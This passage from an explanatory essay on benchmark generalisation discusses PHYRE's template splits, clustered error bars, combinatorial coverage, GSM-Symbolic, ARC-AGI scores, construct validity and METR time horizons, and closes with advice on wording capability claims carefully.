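| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10.0 |
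| 10 | 50 | 500 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 3.7 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.1 |

Fifty tasks from five templates are almost as informative as 5,000 tasks from the same five. Spreading 500 tasks over 50 templates would cut the standard deviation by almost two thirds, but someone would have to design the extra templates by hand, whereas a generator can produce extra tasks with almost no extra work.

Averaging over ten splits reduces the uncertainty less than it would if the splits were independent. Each split has five test templates and there are only 25 templates in total, so ten splits have to reuse some. The DQN's average can therefore be no more precise than a single test on all 25, which would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, compared with 3.2 points (10.2/√10) for independent splits. With a standard error of 4.6 points, a 95% interval for success on further templates of the same sort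 would run from about 25% to 44%.

### Clustered standard errors

Researchers can calculate this kind of uncertainty from a single test without assuming that r is the same for every template. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups. Let s_ic be the result on task i of template c, s̄ the average over all n tasks, and SE₀ the usual standard error for unrelated tasks. Then

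SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄).

The sum runs over pairs of different tasks from the same template. If both results in a pair tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the results are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Miller applied the formula to results from three language benchmarks. RACE-H and DROP ask several questions about each text passage, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The clustered standard error was 1.10 times the usual one on RACE-H, 1.88 times on MGSM and 3.05 times on DROP. For the DQN on PHYRE, the ratio is √23, or about 4.8. PHYRE's ratio is larger than MGSM's because each of its groups has 100 tasks instead of ten. The correlation within groups is slightly lower on PHYRE than on MGSM, where the ratio implies about 0.28.

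When all templates have the same number of tasks, the overall score and its standard error can be calculated from the template averages alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program is tested on 100 tasks from each of five new templates and solves 65%, 50%, 30%, 20% and 10% of them, an average of 35%. The standard error calculated from these five scores is 10 points, and a 95% interval that allows for having only five templates runs from 7% to 63%. The usual formula, which treats the 500 tasks as unrelated, gives a standard error of 2.1 points and a 95% interval of 31% to 39%.

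Miller's formula would give a standard error of 8.9 points here and, with the usual multiplier of 1.96, an interval of about 17% to 53%. This interval is still too narrow because the formula works well only with many groups. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) makes a similar objection to error bars that rely on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent numbers follow a bell curve. For a claim about new layouts, it is the number of templates that has to be large.

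Miller also advises researchers to report the number of groups next to the number of questions. Readers can judge coverage much better from "500 tasks from 5 templates" than from "500 tasks". Reporting results for each template would be better still, because an average of 35% could mean that a program is unreliable everywhere, solving about a third of the tasks in each template, or that it solves almost every task in a third of the templates and none in the rest. In the second case, the program seems to have learned something that works for some layouts.

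A comparison between two models can be more precise than either model's score, because a hard template usually lowers both scores. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference on each question and putting the error bar on the average difference. PHYRE's official splits allow a similar comparison. The DQN that keeps learning during the test beat the plain DQN on all ten cross-template splits. The standard deviation of its lead was about 7 AUCCESS points, half the 14 expected if the two models' scores were unrelated. Bakhtin and colleagues compared their agents split by split for this reason, although their statistical test treats the ten splits as independent.

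Detecting small differences between models still takes a lot of data. In an example with fairly typical assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference four times out of five takes about 970 independent questions. The tasks in PHYRE's one-ball tier are far from independent.

Most researchers do not yet use these methods. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, reports that most evaluation papers still give scores without error bars.

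### Templates as a random sample

The right error bar depends on the claim. Yarkoni argues in *The generalizability crisis* (2020) that a statistical analysis has to allow for variation in everything a researcher wants to generalise over. Yarkoni distinguishes fixed effects, which have to stay the same for a repeat of the study to address the same question, from random effects, which could vary without changing that question.

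For the claim "this program does well on new tasks from these 25 templates", the templates are fixed, and the within-template standard deviation of 1.9 points is a reasonable guide. For the claim "this program can solve one-ball puzzles", the templates are only examples, and another set would have served equally well. The analysis should then treat them as random:

result = overall average + template effect + remaining variation.

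The correlation r is the template effect's share of the total variance. For the DQN on new templates, an r of 0.22 means the success rates of individual templates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

In Yarkoni's main example, from psychology, researchers at 31 sites tested more than 2,000 people to find out whether describing a criminal's face makes it harder to recognise later. They concluded that the effect was robust, but everyone had watched the same video. Yarkoni repeated the analysis, assuming that the effect also varies between videos, though less than it varied between sites. The 95% interval then included effects in the opposite direction. Adding participants would not have solved this problem, just as adding tasks per template would not solve PHYRE's.

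The method has two limitations when applied to PHYRE. First, PHYRE's templates are not a random sample, so the error bars apply, at best, to other templates the same designers might have made in the same way. Second, an analysis can only estimate the effect of something that varies in the data. PHYRE has a single setting for gravity, so its scores cannot show how results would change with gravity. Yarkoni likewise had only one video and had to assume a value for the variation between videos.

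### Counting combinations

Software testers have a way to count the situations missing from a benchmark, which an error bar doesn't show. Some bugs appear only when two or three settings coincide, and *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier evidence that interactions among a few components cause nearly all software failures. Testers therefore try to include every combination of t settings, for some small t, without running every possible configuration. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, notes that any set of tests covers at least some proportion of these combinations, so testers can also measure the coverage of an existing set.

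The measure is a simple fraction:

t-way coverage = (different t-way combinations in the data) / (all valid t-way combinations).

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted this measure to compare two data sets. Cody and colleagues use a version that measures what share of the combinations in the test data never occurs in the training data.

For example, Kang and colleagues built scenes in PHYRE's simulator that each contain four of eight object types. There are 28 possible pairs of types, 56 triples and 70 quadruples. Each scene contains six pairs, four triples and one quadruple.

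Six templates of four types each are enough to cover every pair of the eight types. One way is to divide the types into four couples, A, B, C and D, and make a template from every two couples: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Fewer than six templates can't cover every pair. Each type has to appear with seven others but appears with only three per template, so it must be in at least three templates. The eight types therefore need at least 24 places, which takes six templates of four.

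But six templates contain at most 6 × 4 = 24 of the 56 triples (43%) and 6 of the 70 quadruples (9%). The smallest set of templates that covers all 56 triples has 14. One such set comes from labelling the eight types with the binary numbers 000 to 111 and taking every group of four labels that has an even number of 1s in each digit position. Any three labels then determine the fourth, so each triple appears in exactly one template.

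| Training templates | Pairs (of 28) | Triples (of 56) | Quadruples (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, well chosen | 28 | 24 | 6 |
| 14, well chosen | 28 | 56 | 14 |
| 30, random choice | 28 | about 53 | 30 |
| 60, any choice | 28 | at least 54 | 60 |

Triple coverage may help explain why Kang and colleagues' models improved most between 6 and 30 training templates. It more than doubled over that step (if the 30 were chosen roughly at random) and then hardly changed, whereas pair coverage was complete from the start. But these are only three data points, and the number of videos and quadruples also grew.

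The six templates made from couples allow a more direct test. Of the 64 quadruples they leave unseen, 48 have two of their four triples in training, and the other 16, which take one type from each couple, have none. If a model makes more mistakes on the 16 than on the 48, and the scenes are otherwise equally difficult, it probably depends on having seen the triples. A model that had learned how each pair interacts should do about equally well on both.

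### What a coverage count can miss

Objects that appear together don't necessarily interact. Kang and colleagues' eight types include a group of fixed balls and a fixed bar, which can never collide with each other, yet the pair counts as covered. A jar and a bar may also stay at opposite ends of a scene for a whole run. The simulator calculates every collision, so researchers could instead count which pairs touch and how often. Frequency matters because a network usually needs many examples of a combination to learn from it, whereas a single run may expose a bug in software.

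Coverage of continuous quantities such as speed and size is harder to measure, because someone first has to divide them into bins. For example, Kang and colleagues used a training set with speeds of only 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4. With two bins for the range from 1 to 4, the training data cover both, and coverage is 100%. With 12 bins of width 0.25, coverage is 17%. Narrower bins reveal the gap between the two speed ranges, but they also increase the number of combinations to cover. Ten quantities with ten bins each have 4,500 two-way combinations and 120,000 three-way combinations.

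When measuring coverage, the choice of what to count matters most. Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: which digit it was, whether it contained a closed loop, how dark it was, and which region it fell in on a map that another network had made by grouping similar images. They counted a test image as covered if every pair of its factor values had occurred in training. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network was right on 49% of the covered images and 18% of the others. At 15 degrees, it was right on 96% and 81%.

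Coverage can therefore identify difficult test items. But when the researchers left out the map region, they found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotation hardly changes the darkness of an image or whether it has a loop. Even with all four factors, the share of test combinations missing from training predicted overall accuracy poorly. Accuracy fell from 75% at 30 degrees of rotation to 17% at 90 degrees, while this share stayed between 5% and 10% with no clear trend. The share of training combinations missing from the test did rise as accuracy fell.

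PHYRE's coverage could look excellent or very poor, depending on which factors are chosen. The 25 templates probably include every pair of body types, but they cover few of the possible relative positions of those bodies.

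## What follows for benchmarks of other kinds of reasoning?

PHYRE's gap between familiar and new templates might be specific to physics puzzles, where a player may understand the scene but still aim badly. School mathematics is a useful comparison because it involves no aiming. A model that has learned the method for a word problem should get the right answer whatever the numbers are.

### School mathematics from templates

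In 2021, OpenAI published GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school-level word problems that became a standard test of language models. The problems are public, so models may have been trained on them. To check for this, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) replaced the names and numbers in 100 of the test problems with variables and used a program to generate 50 new versions of each.

Most of the models tested did somewhat worse on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, solved 87 of the 100 original problems but averaged 79.1% on the new versions. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, solved 95 and averaged 94.9%.

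The researchers also added sentences that look relevant but don't affect the answer. One problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five were rather small, and some models subtracted those five from the total. Unlike minimal pairs, which test whether a model notices a change that matters, these problems test whether it ignores irrelevant information. Accuracy fell by about 66 percentage points for the worst-affected model, 32 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

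In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) criticised the original researchers for treating variation in a model's score across the 50 sets of questions as a sign of fragile reasoning. If a model gets 79.1% right, chance alone would make its score vary by about four points between sets of 100 questions, and Gemma's varied by three. Only a few models, including Gemma with a drop of almost eight points, had drops larger than chance usually produces.

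The new versions were also harder in at least one case. In the original problem, a tube of bouncy balls brings someone's total number of toys to 62, and the model has to work out that the tube held 14. The template for this problem uses totals of at least 100 and answers of at least 85. Language models make more mistakes with larger numbers, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from the larger numbers rather than from memorisation of the original problems.

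Neither criticism accounts for the results with irrelevant sentences, where accuracy fell by far more than chance could explain. But those results have another weakness. A reader might take the remark about small kiwis as a hint to leave them out of the count, because every number in a school problem normally matters.

Changing only the numbers in a problem keeps the solution method the same, as in PHYRE's within-template test. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a cross-template test because it edits 279 competition problems so that the original method no longer works. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 16 points, and models sometimes applied the old method anyway. Some of the drop may reflect harder problems, as with I-PHYRE's compositional games.

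So models can depend on familiar problems outside physics too, although by 2024 the strongest ones showed little sign of it when only the numbers changed. Later results contradict the wider conclusion that language models can't reason logically. As OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions, GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that had been open for decades. No model could do that by putting new numbers into an old solution. GPT-5.6 Sol might still be misled by an irrelevant sentence in a word problem, which is a different test.

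### ARC-AGI and the attempt to make every task new

Every task in the ARC-AGI benchmarks has its own rule, which is meant to keep systems from relying on familiar problems. François Chollet introduced the first version in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he argued that skill at a fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new, which requires tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. PHYRE's cross-template test doesn't meet this condition, since anyone can study all its templates.

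In the first two versions, a task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and some rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, such as filling every enclosed area with a certain colour. The player must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and the organisers keep the final test tasks hidden. In PHYRE's terms, each task is roughly its own template.

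The first version of ARC stayed hard for AI systems for about five years, until a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, or 87.5% with far more computing power. The second version, with harder rules, appeared in March 2025 and stayed hard for less than two years. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the competition's winner scored 24% on it. By late December 2025, the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public tasks using GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won the competition with 91.25% on hidden tasks, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

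Much of this progress came from systems that check their own answers. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Several agents independently write and test programs that turn the first grid in each example into the second, and another agent then inspects and revises their answers. This is a legitimate way to find a rule, and it works well here because the example grids show at once whether a candidate rule is wrong. Such a quick check is seldom available elsewhere.

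Hidden tasks prevent a system from memorising answers, but developers can still specialise in ARC's kind of task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the third version, acknowledges that even carefully made fixed test sets become open to overfitting as developers produce training data aimed at them. The organisers had noticed that Gemini 3 used ARC's usual numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the second version's public leaderboard, which is higher than the winning score of 2025, though on different tasks. Such a small network can presumably do little else, so a system with very narrow ability can score 36% on this benchmark.

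The third version replaced the grids with small turn-based games in March 2026. The games come without stated rules or goals, so the player has to explore, work out how each game behaves and decide what to aim for. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Like AUCCESS, it therefore mixes whether the player succeeds with how quickly it does so. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the series, says nobody can memorise the games because the test set is hidden.

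Early scores were very low, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for such a capable model. OpenAI was also puzzled, and found that two settings were lowering the score. The score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. The model also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

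ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* now gives results for two ways of running a model. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other set-up uses a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The table combines the best results for GPT-6 Astra with those that Faisal reports for three other models.

| Model | Standard set-up (%) | With provider adapter (%) |
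|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The standard set-up is the better basis for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike. The adapter gives the better estimate of what a model can do, and by that measure these games are nearly solved. Gemini's main difficulty is remembering what it has already worked out, but its 49.8% score alone could suggest that it fails to learn the rules of half the games. The benchmark understated the model's ability for a reason unrelated to finding rules, much as providing only a single starting frame understated the video models' ability with the swinging lamp.

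There is also direct evidence that GPT-6 Astra learned rules. ARC Prize observed it writing down game mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand for tracking the game state. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. This is about as convincing as success on new templates can be, although the same designers made the hidden and public games. Games by other designers would be a further test. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027 that is meant to require new ideas.

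### Does the test measure what its name says?

A network with 76 million parameters scores 36% on a test of general intelligence. This raises the question of construct validity, or whether a test measures the quality it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and anxiety. Physical reasoning is another such quality. A PHYRE score depends on physical reasoning, but also on aim and familiarity with the templates.

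*Measuring what Matters* examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with this question. Twenty-nine reviewers read 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. For each benchmark, they recorded what it was supposed to measure, how its makers defined that, where the tasks came from, how the scoring worked and what the article's conclusions were.

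About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were of disputed concepts. Just over half gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing models. These counts describe what the articles reported, so a benchmark with no stated justification may still be a good one, though its users have no particular reason to think so.

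One way to check what a benchmark measures is to compare its scores with those on other tests. Tests of the same ability should give similar results, which psychologists call convergent validity, and tests of different abilities should agree less, which they call discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. The physics games in *DeepPHY* would probably show weak convergent validity. Among the models tested, o3 was the best at I-PHYRE but did far worse at billiards than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

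### Can a narrow benchmark still rank models correctly?

Someone choosing between two models only needs to know which is better. A narrow benchmark may rank them well enough for that even if it badly misstates how good they are, and there is a lot of evidence that many benchmarks rank models well enough for this purpose.

The best-known example is the rebuilt ImageNet test set, on which image classifiers did worse but kept their order. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) found that later models' advantage grew slightly on the new images. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures, the figure was about 1.7. The researchers had expected signs of overfitting, because the field had been choosing models by the same test images for years. If the later models had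 merely been better adapted to those images, their advantage should have shrunk on new ones.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that part of the drop occurred because the selection method had made the new images harder than intended. After they corrected for this, less than four points of an average drop of almost 12 remained unexplained.

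*Accuracy on the Line* (John Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding to hundreds of models and to larger changes in the data, such as satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras. If Φ⁻¹ is the function that converts a share into the matching position on a bell curve, most models lay close to a straight line,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data).

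A low value of a means that all the models do worse on the new data, and a positive b means that the models that did better on the original data still do better on the new data.

The linear relationship between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on new data was much weaker for images of tissue from different hospitals and for some artificial distortions. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found real data sets on which the models that did best on familiar data did worse than others on new data, as would be expected if they relied on shortcuts. CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of varied images from the internet, does much better on some new data than would be expected from the trend for ordinary ImageNet models.

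PHYRE's published scores show the same pattern on a small scale. On the within-template test, the DQN scores lowest, followed by the best forward-prediction system, then RPIN, then Ahmed and colleagues' network. On the cross-template test, only the top two swap places, and their scores are 0.3 points apart. The within-template test greatly overstates how well these networks handle new layouts, but it would have been a reasonable guide to which one to use.

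Rankings on familiar tasks seem to predict rankings on unfamiliar ones mainly when the models were built and trained in similar ways, because their scores then drop by similar amounts. The order reversed in comparisons between different kinds of agent. The memory agent did worse than random placement on familiar templates but better on new ones. In Phy-Q, the hand-written agents passed fewer tasks than the neural networks on known templates but more on new ones.

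Scores on different language-model benchmarks also move together to a large extent. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in dozens of open models' scores on standard benchmarks. This is partly because the models ranged from very small to very large, and a large model beats a tiny one at almost everything. The result is therefore less useful for choosing between two leading models. In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI analysed a wider range of benchmarks and found a second factor on which Claude models stood out. They were strong at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

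*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a larger exception, in which language models scored above 90% on many parts of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, but below 20% on the second version of ARC-AGI. The survey concludes that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are unrelated challenges. However, the survey was already out of date when it appeared in March 2026, because Poetiq's system had passed 70% on the public tasks three months earlier. The same companies' models have since improved at both. Two scores can diverge for a year or two and then rise together, so a gap at one moment is weak evidence that the abilities are separate.

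### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes what may be the most widely cited measure of progress in AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR has models attempt many tasks and fits a curve to the results, roughly

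chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

In a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach time horizons of about 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

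METR warns against readings such as "AI can now do 27 hours of a person's work". Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can usually score them. The people timed were new to the task, so their times are probably longer than those of someone who knows the project. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks part of it.

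A time horizon also hides differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a person is therefore not enough to predict whether the model can do it.

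In 2025, METR also estimated time horizons from existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, video understanding, computer use and driving. Most grew exponentially, but from very different levels. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, though they doubled about as fast. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

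The November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on these tasks too. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But there are only a few such tasks, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates, as Faisal notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

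The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves, which is another version of the argument about ranking. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2024 changed less, from 109 days to 89. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the human times were treated and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if those times were all off in the same direction by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

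AI time horizons can double at a steady rate while the difficulty of the tasks rises unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the systems. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

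The claim that most needs support is that horizons on METR's tasks apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from other benchmark scores, and because an hour for a newcomer to a task isn't the same as an hour for an employee who knows it. Still, the effects of these two problems would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33, and METR's own results on messy tasks also suggest that its horizons are too long for ordinary work.

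### How to word a claim

A generalisation claim should show readers which cases the evidence includes. For physics benchmarks, researchers should name the tasks and report how the test tasks differed from the training tasks, how much the results varied, and which relevant cases nobody tested. For large pretrained models, they should also give the date and describe the software around the model. For example, "GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3" omits that the model scored 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning. If the training data are unknown, researchers should say so, because they then have no split between training and test tasks to describe.

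The verb matters as well. "Solved" reports a result, while "understands" or "can reason about" is a conclusion that needs its own argument. The following sentence about the original PHYRE network draws such a conclusion from a single number:

> The DQN can reason about physics, as its score of 78 on PHYRE shows.

A version that stays within the evidence is longer:

On PHYRE's one-ball puzzles, the DQN solved 81% of new tasks within ten attempts when it had trained on the same 25 layouts. On layouts it had not seen, it solved only 35%, with a standard deviation of 10 points over ten splits, each with five test layouts. Neither test varied gravity, materials or the types of object.

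The second sentence is still useful to someone choosing a network for more puzzles on the same layouts, because they can expect the DQN to solve about four in five. Someone with a new layout can see that the odds are closer to one in three and depend heavily on the layout. If the two percentages had been about equal, it would have been fair to write that the DQN solves most one-ball puzzles of the kind PHYRE's designers make. A claim about physics in general would still need tests with other objects and forces.
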